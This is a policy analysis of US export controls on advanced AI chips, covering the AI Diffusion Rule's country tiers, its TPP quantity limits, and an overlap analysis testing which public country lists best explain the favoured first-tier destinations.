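# Country tiers for AI chip exports: how classification criteria decide which states are restricted

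## What is an access tier for AI chips?

An access tier is a group of countries that face the same conditions for buying controlled AI chips. These chips are the advanced processors that companies link together by the thousand to train and run AI systems, and the United States has restricted their export since October 2022. Companies in some countries can order the chips without the US government's permission. Companies in other countries need permission first, and those in a few, above all China, should expect a refusal unless special conditions hold.

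The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. They belong to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a much older body of law on goods with both civilian and military uses. "Tier" is more a commentator's word than a legal one. BIS works with country lists, some of which date back to the 1990s, and when it sets the same conditions for every country on a list, those countries form a tier.

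### Why the United States controls AI chips

The controls were first aimed at China's armed forces. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) argued in its second round of rules that advanced chips help in developing weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and surveillance tools, and that China wanted to use AI models trained on them to surpass the militaries of the United States and its allies. BIS's later *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added concerns about cyberattacks and about models that could help a non-expert design and produce a chemical or biological weapon.

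Governments aim export controls at chips rather than models partly because of how developers build a model. They feed it large quantities of data while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The basic design of a model is often public, or a competitor can work it out. But training a leading model also takes thousands of processors, which are physical goods that a government can stop at a port.

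BIS also saw reasons to allow exports. It argued in the AI Diffusion Rule that the world would miss much of the economic and social benefit of AI unless vetted foreign companies could obtain chips in large quantities, and that US developers might need to build large clusters abroad. Governments use tiers when they want to allow sales to most of the world while keeping the same goods from a few countries.

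That makes leakage the central practical problem, and it takes two main forms. One is diversion, in which a lawfully exported chip is passed to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have it. BIS held in 2025 that the risk varies by destination and buyer but never falls to zero, even when the buyer has passed vetting and the country is an ally with its own strong export controls.

Remote access is the use of chips in a data centre abroad over a network, without possessing them, so only data crosses a border. The law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the export regulations. Under that interpretation, a Chinese company could rent the use of chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. BIS narrowed this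 gap only in November 2026, when it began to require a licence for chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries.

The regulations measure how "large" a shipment or data centre is by its total processing performance (TPP). A single chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The TPP of a shipment or data centre is the sum of the TPP of all its chips, according to the regulatory text that CustomsMobile reproduces. The November 2026 threshold is 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In another rule, BIS uses a ceiling of 21,000 TPP per chip and gives Nvidia's H200 as an example of a chip below it. About 570 chips at that ceiling would reach the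 threshold.

### How a control works in practice

BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts an exporter has to establish about a sale: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

The seller first classifies the item by finding its code on the Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Goods that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates but has not listed are classed as EAR99, which BIS describes as often covering low-technology consumer goods that in many cases need no licence. A seller may ask BIS to rule on an item's class, but a seller who misclassifies an item must still apply for a licence.

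The seller then checks the destination. For most goods, this means consulting the Country Chart, a grid with a row for each country and a column for each reason for control. An "X" in the cell means the export requires a licence, which is government permission obtained beforehand. For AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead specifies the destinations in a separate provision, under the heading "regional stability". BIS counts regional stability among its unilateral reasons for control, whereas reasons such as nuclear non-proliferation and missile technology rest on agreements among many states. No international body decides which countries require a licence for AI chips, so the US government has to make and explain that choice itself.

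The buyer can trigger a licence requirement even where the destination does not. One check is whether the buyer is on the Entity List, where BIS places organisations when it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that they act, or may come to act, against US security or foreign policy interests. Another is whether the buyer counts as Chinese, which it does if it or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) has its headquarters in China. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Frankfurt therefore needs a licence that a German company in the same city does not.

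These checks have three possible outcomes. The sale may need no licence. It may need one but qualify for a licence exception, a standing permission that replaces an individual licence when set conditions are met. BIS created one for some AI chips in 2023, called Notified Advanced Computing. Otherwise the seller must apply for a licence, and the result depends largely on the review standard BIS has committed to in advance. Under a presumption of approval, BIS starts out in favour of granting the licence. Under case-by-case review, it starts with no presumption either way. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to, and many sellers therefore do not apply. When BIS relaxed this standard for some sales to China in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it expected about 100 more applications a year.

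Since that relaxation, in January 2026, a seller of H200s to a buyer inside China can get case-by-case review if it meets a list of conditions. For instance, independent testers in the United States must check the chips, and H200 shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received. The same chip going to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country still faces a presumption of denial, so a Chinese firm may have a better chance of getting the chips at home than abroad.

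### What the country lists were made for

The regulations sort countries into lettered Country Groups. BIS built its chip controls largely from these groups, most of which had other purposes.

Group A shows which countries belong to clubs of exporting states. The current table, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, has columns for four of them: the Wassenaar Arrangement (A:1, conventional arms and dual-use goods), the Missile Technology Control Regime (A:2), the Australia Group (A:3, chemical and biological weapons) and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (A:4). Members can trade more easily in the goods their club covers. For example, certain nuclear-related items need a licence for every destination except the countries in A:4, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Two more columns, A:5 and A:6, are not tied to a single club and are used to sort countries for a licence exception for strategic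 goods.

Even the columns based on membership in export control groups don't exactly match the membership lists. China, Russia and Belarus belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but BIS leaves all three out of A:4, the column for that group.

Group D lists countries that concern the United States, sorted by type of concern. D:1 covers national security, D:2 nuclear weapons, D:3 chemical and biological weapons, and D:4 missile technology. A country can move between groups when relations change. In 2019, the United States moved Venezuela from Group B, whose members get favourable treatment for certain security-related goods, to D:1 through D:4 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2019).

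D:5, by contrast, lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the State Department decides which countries are on it. If BIS's list differs from the State Department's, the State Department's prevails. BIS has thus tied its strictest treatment of AI chips to a list that the State Department keeps for the arms trade.

The chip rules almost always list Macau alongside group D:5, although Macau is not in that group. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items Expanded*, this is because Macau is a special administrative region of China and BIS wanted to prevent diversion through it.

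### From October 2022 to November 2026

The rules on AI chips have changed often, and the same country may have stood in a different position from one year to the next. The main steps were these:

- October 2022: In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and of some of the equipment for making them, with provisions taking effect on 7, 12 and 21 October.
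- October 2023: BIS extended the licence requirement for the chips to countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5 that are not also in A:5 or A:6, and to companies anywhere with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau.
- January 2025: BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which made the licence requirement worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers, with compliance due from 15 May.
- May 2025: Amid protests from industry and from US allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule.
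- May 2026: BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau still needed a licence wherever they were.
- November 2026: With *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, brought large-scale remote access under control and added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

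(In the last of these texts "SI", for "Super Intelligence", stands where earlier ones have "AI". An executive order changed the word, and the chips are the same.)

Chip export controls had three access tiers before the AI Diffusion Rule, though they weren't called tiers. After October 2023, a buyer in most of Europe needed no licence, a buyer in a D:4 country outside A:5 and A:6 needed one but had a presumption of approval, and a buyer in China faced a presumption of denial. The AI Diffusion Rule changed which countries were in each tier and on what terms, and extended the system to the rest of the world.

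### Status, conduct and capability

Any tier scheme needs a test for deciding which tier each country belongs in. Governments use, or could use, tests based on different criteria, and the differences are easy to see in the example of a library that lends rare manuscripts.

A status criterion classifies a country by what it is, such as an ally, a treaty member or a state already on an older list, much as a library might lend only to members of certain universities. Membership in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, is a clear example.

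A conduct criterion looks at what a country does, such as the export controls it has enacted and how it enforces them. US regulations already use one for certain chip-making equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security waives a licence requirement on shipments from a country that "has implemented equivalent controls", which means it lists the same item and reviews licences in the same way. Rules often mix conduct and status criteria, and this waiver also has a status test that excludes companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau.

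A capability criterion concerns what a country or its companies could do with the chips, or how well they can secure them. For example, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on H200-class chips requires the recipient to show how it protects the site that houses the chips and how it screens its customers, although this test applies to companies rather than countries.

A state's status is easy to check, because anyone can look it up on a list in a minute. Assessing its conduct or capability takes inspectors, data and judgement, and both can change. But status is useful only to the extent that it predicts what the restriction is meant to secure, just as a library that lends manuscripts to university members benefits from that rule only to the extent that members are better at returning them.

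### When a placement is an anomaly

An old legal principle holds that like cases should be treated alike. Applying it to countries requires deciding which similarities matter, since any two countries are alike in some ways and different in others. For an export control, the sensible test is the control's purpose. A tier placement is therefore anomalous if it treats two countries differently when they are alike in what the control is meant to protect, or treats them alike when they differ in that respect.

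Suppose two countries have equally competent customs services, similar data centre companies and no record of smuggling, but only one joined a missile-technology agreement in the 1990s. It would be anomalous to let the member buy chips freely and make the other apply for a licence, unless membership is evidence of something relevant to chips. It would be equally anomalous to put a country whose traders regularly resell chips to China in the same tier as one whose traders do not.

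The control has more than one purpose. If the only aim is to keep chips from certain militaries, the risk of diversion and remote access is nearly all that matters. But BIS also cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress made US technological leadership a matter of national security. That aim might justify a stricter tier for a country with a strong AI industry of its own, even if no chips were ever diverted from it. Anyone who calls a country's placement anomalous therefore has to say which purpose they are judging it against. A government defending the placement has to do the same, and its defence is weaker if it comes up with the purpose only after someone complains.

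A government may find its tier expensive, insulting or harmful to an alliance even when the tier matches the risk, so an unwelcome placement is not necessarily an anomaly. Nor does a lack of complaints show that a placement is right, because a country that buys chips freely and leaks them has good reason to keep quiet, as do the companies that sell to it.

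## How did the AI Diffusion Rule rank countries?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any destination, including allies. The rule then lifted most of that requirement for 18 destinations, relaxed it up to fixed quantities for most other countries, and kept the Bureau's existing restrictions on the arms-embargoed countries and Macau.

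### Who was in each tier

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) identified the first-tier members by name. *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) lists Canada, five destinations in Asia and the Pacific (Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand) and twelve in Europe (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Spain, Italy, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland). The United States is a nineteenth entry because BIS also used the list to sort companies by where they are headquartered.

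Buyers in these places could order any number of chips without a licence, as long as their ultimate parent also had its headquarters on the list. In return, they signed a one-time statement promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the first tier, or rent such companies enough computing power to train a frontier model. BIS defined a frontier model as one trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. The seller had to send the statement to BIS only if the buyer's chips added up to 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100s.

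The third tier was Country Group D:5 plus Macau. BIS kept its presumption of denial for exports of any quantity to these destinations. The rule referred to the group without listing its members, and published summaries disagree about which countries were in it. Nextgov's *Commerce announces new export control on US AI products* (2025) omits Sudan. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* includes Sudan but omits Burma, and Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) includes Cyprus but omits Nicaragua.

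The second tier contained every country that BIS had put on neither of the other lists, and its members had nothing else in common. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland were in the same tier as Yemen.

### The limits in the second tier

BIS set its limits in TPP, which most commentators convert into H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* shows the calculation for the H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100. The chip performs 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 989.5 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,832. Dividing each limit by that figure gives the following:

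| Limit | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,699 |
| National allocation, 2025–27 | 790 million | about 49,900 |
| National allocation with government assurances | up to 1.58 billion | about 99,800 |
| Approved national operator, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | about 100,000 |
| Approved national operator, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | about 269,900 |
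| Approved national operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | about 319,900 |

(CSIS puts the national allocation at 49,901, a difference of rounding.)

The national allocation covered 2025 through 2027, so a country that used it up in the first year would have had nothing left for the next two. BIS counted the chips it had licensed since the start of 2025, minus any that owners had since lost, scrapped or resold. It would presume approval until the total reached the limit and then switch to a "policy of denial". Every second-tier country, including India and Yemen, had the same allocation regardless of size.

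CSIS also calculates that the allocation would cover fewer chips with each generation of hardware, falling from 50,000 H100s to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,200 GB300s, because its total computing power was fixed. Developers elsewhere would be building ever larger clusters, so a fixed allocation would have left second-tier countries further behind every year.

Small orders did not count towards a country's allocation. A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence if the chips came directly from the exporter, not through a distributor, and the exporter notified BIS. All subsidiaries of one ultimate parent shared this limit. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of chip orders to qualify, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations. A senior official told Nextgov that the notifications would help the government keep small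 orders out of smuggling channels.

The rule improved access to chips for some countries. CSIS notes that buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had previously needed a licence for any controlled chip. They could now get modest quantities without one. Countries that had faced no restrictions before, including much of eastern Europe, were worse off.

A government could as much as double its country's allocation by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. According to the White House, such an agreement would align the country's export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with those of the United States. A company could start the process by requesting a higher allocation in its licence application and giving BIS contact details for the right officials in the foreign government.

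### Approved data-centre operators

The national allocation limited only some of the chips in a country, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted data-centre operators that it had vetted. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains this with an imaginary company, ABC. Chips that ABC buys under ordinary licences count against the host country's allocation. Once ABC becomes an approved operator, its purchases count against its own allocation instead.

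BIS offered two kinds of approval. Companies with headquarters in the first tier, the United States included, could apply to become a "universal validated end user". With that single approval they could build data centres anywhere outside the third tier, subject to limits on how they spread their computing power:

- no more than 25% of it outside the first tier
- no more than 7% in any one second-tier country
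- for US companies, at least half of it in the United States.

These percentages applied to all the chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. A US company with the equivalent of a million H100s could put 70,000 in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's entire national allocation. To use its full 25%, it would have to spread 250,000 over at least four second-tier countries. Gibson Dunn found no precedent in the US export regulations for telling companies where to keep their computing power in this way.

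Companies from second-tier countries could apply to become a "national validated end user", but needed separate approval for each country where they wanted to build. Each approved company's allocation rose from about 40,000 H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. Several approved companies in one country could each receive the full amount.

To be approved, operators had to meet a US federal standard for cloud security, vet their staff, account for their chips twice a year and rid their supply chains of advanced chips and networking equipment from companies in D:5 or Macau. Server rooms could not have windows. National applicants also had to describe how they would verify that the chips were still in the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

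The rule is unclear about whether a national operator's government also had to be involved in its approval. In its instructions for applicants, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that assurances between the two governments "may be sought" before it approved an operator. The guidelines attached to the same rule made an operator eligible only if the governments had an arrangement. On the stricter reading, a company with excellent security would have been ineligible if its government had no such arrangement.

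Even an operator that met every condition would have faced limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set national operators' allocations roughly 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster it thought necessary for training the most advanced models. No approved operator, not even a US company, could train a frontier model in a second-tier country without separate permission. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan described keeping the infrastructure for frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries as a goal of the rule. The risk of diversion alone would not justify such limits for an operator that had secured its chips perfectly. The goal of keeping frontier training among allies might, but then a country's place in the first tier depends on more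 than how well it prevents smuggling.

### One order, three destinations

Suppose BIS were enforcing the rule, which it never did, and a seller had an order for 10,000 H100s, or about 158 million TPP.

If the buyer is a German cloud company, the sale needs no licence. The company signs its statement. If this is its first order, the total is below 253 million TPP, so the seller does not have to send the statement to BIS. The company can order another 10,000 chips the following month.

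A Polish cloud company would have needed no licence before the rule either. Under the rule, its order is almost six times the annual limit for small orders, so the seller must apply for a licence and attach a firm purchase order. BIS presumes approval if Poland's allocation has room, and the licence is generally valid for one year. The order uses just over a fifth of what Poland may receive under ordinary licences until the end of 2027, so the allocation covers four such orders but is about 100 chips short of five.

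There are other ways to get 10,000 chips into Poland. Six unrelated universities could each buy 1,699 in the same year without a licence, for a total of 10,194. The cloud company could apply to become an approved national operator, and its own allocation would then cover the order from the first quarter of 2025. A US company with universal approval could also build the data centre and rent out the capacity, but it would need at least 143,000 H100-equivalents worldwide to keep 10,000 within the 7% limit.

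A seller can apply for a licence to export to a buyer in China but should expect a refusal, even for a single H100. The small-order exception and the approvals for data-centre operators do not cover China.

### The reasons BIS gave for the 18

In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the 18 as "low-risk destinations" and gave two reasons for choosing them. In each, "the government has implemented measures to prevent diversion of advanced technologies", and an "ecosystem" would encourage firms to use advanced AI models in ways that served the "common national security and foreign policy interests" of the United States and friendly governments. The White House wrote similarly of "robust technology protection regimes" and technology ecosystems "aligned" with US interests.

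These statements contain three tests. Having measures against diversion is a conduct criterion, and having a technology sector that can make good use of the chips is a capability criterion. Alignment with US interests could also be a conduct criterion, but unless someone specifies which conduct counts, it is hard to distinguish from being an ally, which is a status criterion.

BIS also gave more than one version of its reasons. Six pages later, where it explained who could receive the weights of frontier models, it listed the same 18 and again cited measures against diversion. But this time the ecosystem was supposed to encourage "activities that may have significant economic benefits", and BIS did not mention security or foreign policy. The change may just be careless drafting, since the sentence is also missing a word. Still, a neutral country with a strong technology sector, such as Switzerland,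 might meet the economic criterion but not the one about common security interests.

BIS did not explain why it left individual countries out of the first tier. Two outside analyses point to export controls. In Gibson Dunn's reading, the second-tier countries were linked by a US belief that their governments had not yet adopted the kinds of controls on AI chips and computing power that first-tier governments had. CSIS infers an unofficial "secondary filter" that could exclude even a dependable ally if it lacked the capacity or the will to enforce controls like those of the United States. Either explanation may be right, but BIS published no assessment of any country's controls that would allow readers to check. Several of the governments concerned protested.

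BIS also did not publish any measure, threshold or score for the first tier in the preamble or the licensing provisions. A government could not find out which anti-diversion measures it needed, how well it had to enforce them, or how large its technology sector had to be. By contrast, CSIS counts 19 separate requirements for companies seeking approval as universal operators. BIS cited the Export Control Reform Act's requirement that its rules be "transparent, predictable, and timely", and its criteria for companies came much closer to that standard than its two sentences about countries.

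The rule also contained no procedure for joining the first tier. A government that gave assurances would have been added to a second list in the same supplement, which offered a higher allocation but not the first tier's exemption from licences. That list was empty when BIS published the rule in January 2025 and in the version dated 25 February. BIS promised to review the allocations every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, but made no such promise about the list of 18 first-tier countries. Adding a nineteenth would have required amending the rule, and the only formal way to request an amendment was through the public comment period, which ran until 15 May 2025. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters, according to Nextgov, that she fully expected the next administration might make changes after hearing from experts, industry and partner countries.

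## Does any single criterion explain which countries were favoured?

No single criterion explains the choice of the 18 first-tier destinations in the AI Diffusion Rule. They look like a list of close US partners, and parts of the list match familiar groups, but no obvious public list reproduces it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave only general reasons for choosing them. If the 18 had exactly matched the membership of an existing group, outsiders could have inferred the rule, and other governments would have known which group to join.

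The obvious candidates are NATO, the European Union, the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, the four multilateral export control regimes, Country Group A:5 and the countries that lead in making chips or chip-making tools. The counts below use each list as it stood in January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule. BIS has since added the United Arab Emirates to Country Group A. The counts leave out the United States, which is on most of the lists but isn't one of the 18 favoured countries. All the counts and scores are this report's own calculations from the published lists.

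### Measuring the overlap

A candidate rule can go wrong by missing countries that BIS favoured or by admitting countries that it didn't. One score covers both errors:

J = (countries on both lists) / (countries on either list)

This is the Jaccard index, which is 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 if they have no country in common. A rule that admitted every country would capture all 18 but score only about 0.09. The index weights the two errors equally, which a government worried about smuggling might not, so the separate counts are also useful.

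NATO membership illustrates the calculation. NATO (2024) lists 32 members, or 31 without the United States. Twelve of the 31 are among the 18 favoured destinations: Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. A rule based on NATO membership would therefore miss six destinations (Australia, Ireland, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan) and admit 31 − 12 = 19 countries that BIS put in the second tier. The two lists together contain 18 + 19 = 37 destinations, so J = 12/37, or about 0.32.

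The same method gives these results for the other candidates:

| Rule | Captured (of 18) | Missed | Others admitted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | 12 | 6 | 19 | 12/37 = 0.32 |
| European Union | 10 | 8 | 17 | 10/35 = 0.29 |
| Five Eyes | 4 | 14 | 0 | 4/18 = 0.22 |
| Leading role in chips | 4 | 14 | 0 | 4/18 = 0.22 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 17 | 1 | 30 | 17/48 = 0.35 |
| Australia Group | 17 | 1 | 24 | 17/42 = 0.40 |
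| Wassenaar Arrangement | 17 | 1 | 24 | 17/42 = 0.40 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 17 | 1 | 17 | 17/35 = 0.49 |
| All four regimes | 17 | 1 | 12 | 17/30 = 0.57 |
| Country Group A:5 | 17 | 1 | 20 | 17/38 = 0.45 |
| Country Group A:5 or A:6 | 18 | 0 | 27 | 18/45 = 0.40 |

EU membership explains which countries were in the first tier slightly less well than NATO membership does. In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, an analysis for the Polish Institute of International Affairs, Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025) point out that the rule put ten EU members in the first tier and 17 in the second. The 17 were all the countries that had joined since 2004, plus Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and Austria.

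The two small groups come from the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025). Besides the United States, the Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Carnegie gives Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan as examples of partners with key roles in the AI supply chain. The zero for "others admitted" in the chip row means very little, because Carnegie picked its examples from among the 18. There is no official list of leading chip countries, and a list based on industry data might well include some second-tier countries.

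### The export control regimes

Membership of the multilateral export control regimes explains which countries were favoured better than any other single criterion. It is also the most plausible explanation, since members coordinate controls on sensitive exports. *The multilateral export control regimes*, by Brockmann and Héau, describes the regimes as informal groups that agree by consensus on guidelines and lists of goods to control. Members' commitments are political, not legally binding, and each state carries them out through its own laws.

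Each regime grew out of a different worry:

- Seven supplier states set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's first nuclear test in 1974. It now has 48 members.
- The Australia Group dates from 1985, after a UN investigation found that Western chemicals and equipment had gone into the chemical weapons used in the Iran–Iraq War. It has 42 member countries, plus the EU.
- The G7 countries created the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. It has 35 members and is strictest about missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km.
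- The Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996 and has 42 members. Its control lists include electronics and computers, so it comes closest to AI chips.

None of the four had admitted a new country since India joined the Australia Group in 2018.

Seventeen of the 18 favoured destinations belong to all four regimes, while Taiwan belongs to none. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls* calls the full members a "hard core of like-minded States", which sounds much like BIS's description of the first tier. But twelve other countries also belong to all four: Argentina, Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Greece, Hungary, Luxembourg, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. Under a full-membership test, the first tier would have had 29 destinations instead of 18, and BIS would have needed a special provision to include Taiwan.

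Membership in an export control regime is some evidence that a country can prevent diversion. The Nuclear Suppliers Group considers whether a candidate has a legally based export control system in force, according to its *Participants* page. The Australia Group tells applicants to supply detailed information about their legislation and policy, according to its *Membership* page.

Membership in the export control regimes is weak evidence about enforcement. The Missile Technology Control Regime has no provisions for checking its members' compliance. Russia belongs to three of the regimes and China to one, so some rules based on membership would have put the main targets of the controls in the first tier. The missile regime's members have also affirmed that joining does not entitle a country to obtain technology from another member.

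Membership of an export control regime also doesn't show whether a country has adopted the latest controls on chips. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that Russia has used its veto to keep new items off the regimes' control lists. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement discussed controls on semiconductors and quantum computers there, and some then adopted them nationally, so two members can have quite different rules on chips.

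The mismatches between BIS's regime columns and the official lists have little effect on the results. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) marks Iceland as a Wassenaar participant, but neither the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page nor the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 743* (2025) includes it. BIS's columns also omit Malta, Russia and Ukraine, which are participants. Using BIS's columns rather than the official lists would change each regime's score by less than 0.03. The number of extra countries in all four regimes would still be twelve, with Iceland replacing Ukraine.

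### Country Group A:5

A:5 was the most readily available candidate because BIS had already used it, along with A:6, in its October 2023 chip rule. A:5 contains 37 countries, including every first-tier destination except Taiwan, which is in A:6.

A:5 also contains 20 countries that BIS left out of the first tier, including India. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2018) moved India from A:6 to A:5 because it was a "Major Defense Partner" and had joined three of the four regimes. Mexico had also joined three but remained in A:6, while Croatia, which belongs to the same three as Mexico, is in A:5. So A:5 already depended partly on political judgement, and in 2025 BIS made a different judgement that favoured far fewer countries.

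A:5 and A:6 together include all 18 favoured countries, which no other rule in the table does. But they also include 27 others, and a first tier of 45 countries would have left far fewer buyers subject to national allocations.

### Combining the rules

Perhaps BIS used several criteria at once. Carnegie describes the first tier as a mixture of Five Eyes members, supply-chain partners and "close NATO allies". If all NATO members are counted, this description covers every first-tier destination except Ireland, but it also covers 19 destinations outside the tier, for a score of 17/37, or 0.46.

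The criterion fits much better if "close" excludes the 14 countries that joined NATO between 1999 and 2020. It then wrongly includes only five countries: Greece, Iceland, Luxembourg, Portugal and Türkiye. A similar version uses the EU instead of NATO and excludes members admitted since 2004. It wrongly leaves out Norway and includes Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal.

A Cold War list matches BIS's 18 more closely than any rule in the first table. It consists of the countries that belonged to or cooperated with COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which Western states restricted exports to the Eastern bloc. COCOM had 17 members and six cooperating countries when it ceased to exist in 1994. The members can be identified by removing the cooperating countries and other newcomers, which the Wassenaar Arrangement names, from the Arrangement's 33 founders.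 Without the United States, members and cooperating countries come to 22. Sixteen of them are among BIS's 18, so J is 16/24, or 0.67. Adding the four chip countries brings in the two missing destinations, South Korea and Taiwan.

| Combination | Captured (of 18) | Missed | Others admitted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes, chip countries and all of NATO | 17 | 1 | 19 | 17/37 = 0.46 |
| Five Eyes, chip countries and NATO without the 1999–2020 entrants | 17 | 1 | 5 | 17/23 = 0.74 |
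| Five Eyes, chip countries and EU members admitted before 2004 | 17 | 1 | 4 | 17/22 = 0.77 |
| COCOM members, cooperating countries and chip countries | 18 | 0 | 6 | 18/24 = 0.75 |

These scores are inflated because the cut-off dates were chosen after seeing which countries were favoured, and trying enough combinations will turn up some that fit fairly well. The three best scores are also within 0.04 of each other, even though they are based on a military alliance, an economic union and a defunct export control body. A score of 0.75 is therefore poor evidence that officials reasoned in any of these ways.

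The COCOM result may still indicate what kind of list BIS drew up. According to Brockmann and Héau, the Wassenaar Arrangement marked a move away from using export controls against a specific group of adversaries. The AI Diffusion Rule was aimed at specific adversaries, so its favoured group could plausibly look more like COCOM's than Wassenaar's.

### Why no combination can reproduce the list

No combination of these lists can reproduce the tiers. Ireland was in the first tier and Austria in the second, but they have the same status on every list tested here. Both are in the EU, all four regimes and A:5, and both cooperated with COCOM. Neither is in NATO, the Five Eyes, A:6 or Carnegie's group of chip countries.

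Denmark and Luxembourg are another such pair. Only Denmark was in the first tier, although both countries are in NATO, the EU, all four regimes and A:5, and both were members of COCOM. Both also joined NATO in 1949, the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1984 and the missile regime in 1990.

BIS must therefore have used information not in these lists, or made exceptions. A broader definition of the chip industry might separate one of the pairs, but BIS would have had to set a minimum size for a country's chip sector.

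The missing information could be a confidential assessment. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it had spent a year studying possible controls with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and with the intelligence agencies. Those officials may have had evidence about smuggling routes, customs enforcement or companies' ties to China that membership lists don't show. If they scored every country the same way and Austria fell just below Ireland, the list would be consistent, even though outsiders could not reconstruct it. The poor fit with public lists is equally compatible with such an assessment and with officials settling difficult cases one at a time, for reasons that varied.

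None of the 13 countries that joined the EU since 2004 was in the first tier, and neither was any of the 14 that joined NATO between 1999 and 2020. If officials had assessed each country separately, one might expect at least one or two to pass. They could all have failed for similar reasons, since countries that joined in the same period may share weaknesses in enforcement or technology. Without seeing the assessments, nobody outside the government can tell whether accession date, a status criterion, influenced the result.

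## Which placements were disputed, and what can be said for them?

Many of the complaints about the AI Diffusion Rule came from second-tier countries that considered themselves US allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not explain individual placements in the rule, and officials in Warsaw and Brussels said they got no explanation when they asked. Any security reason for a particular placement therefore has to be inferred. Outside analysts have proposed most of these reasons, though one for Switzerland can be drawn from the government's own announcements.

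### Poland and the Baltic states

Under the rule, a German company could have ordered any number of chips, while a Polish company would have faced a quota. Both countries belong to NATO, the EU and all four multilateral export control regimes. Pablo Chavez and Matthew Eitel, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, described Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania as frontline states that had committed themselves to preventing diversion, and urged President Trump to promote all four to the first tier.

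Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's digital affairs minister, called the decision on Poland's tier "incomprehensible" and said Washington had not informed the country of it, according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). The Polish embassy asked for the rationale, and the US side promised political and technical consultations. Deputy minister Dariusz Standerski later said, in a news report reposted by Froggyweb, that the outgoing administration "was unable to provide us with a specific reason" for the placement. Brussels Report's *Securing AI Chips in the Global Race to Build AI Hubs* also states that Poland never got a clear answer.

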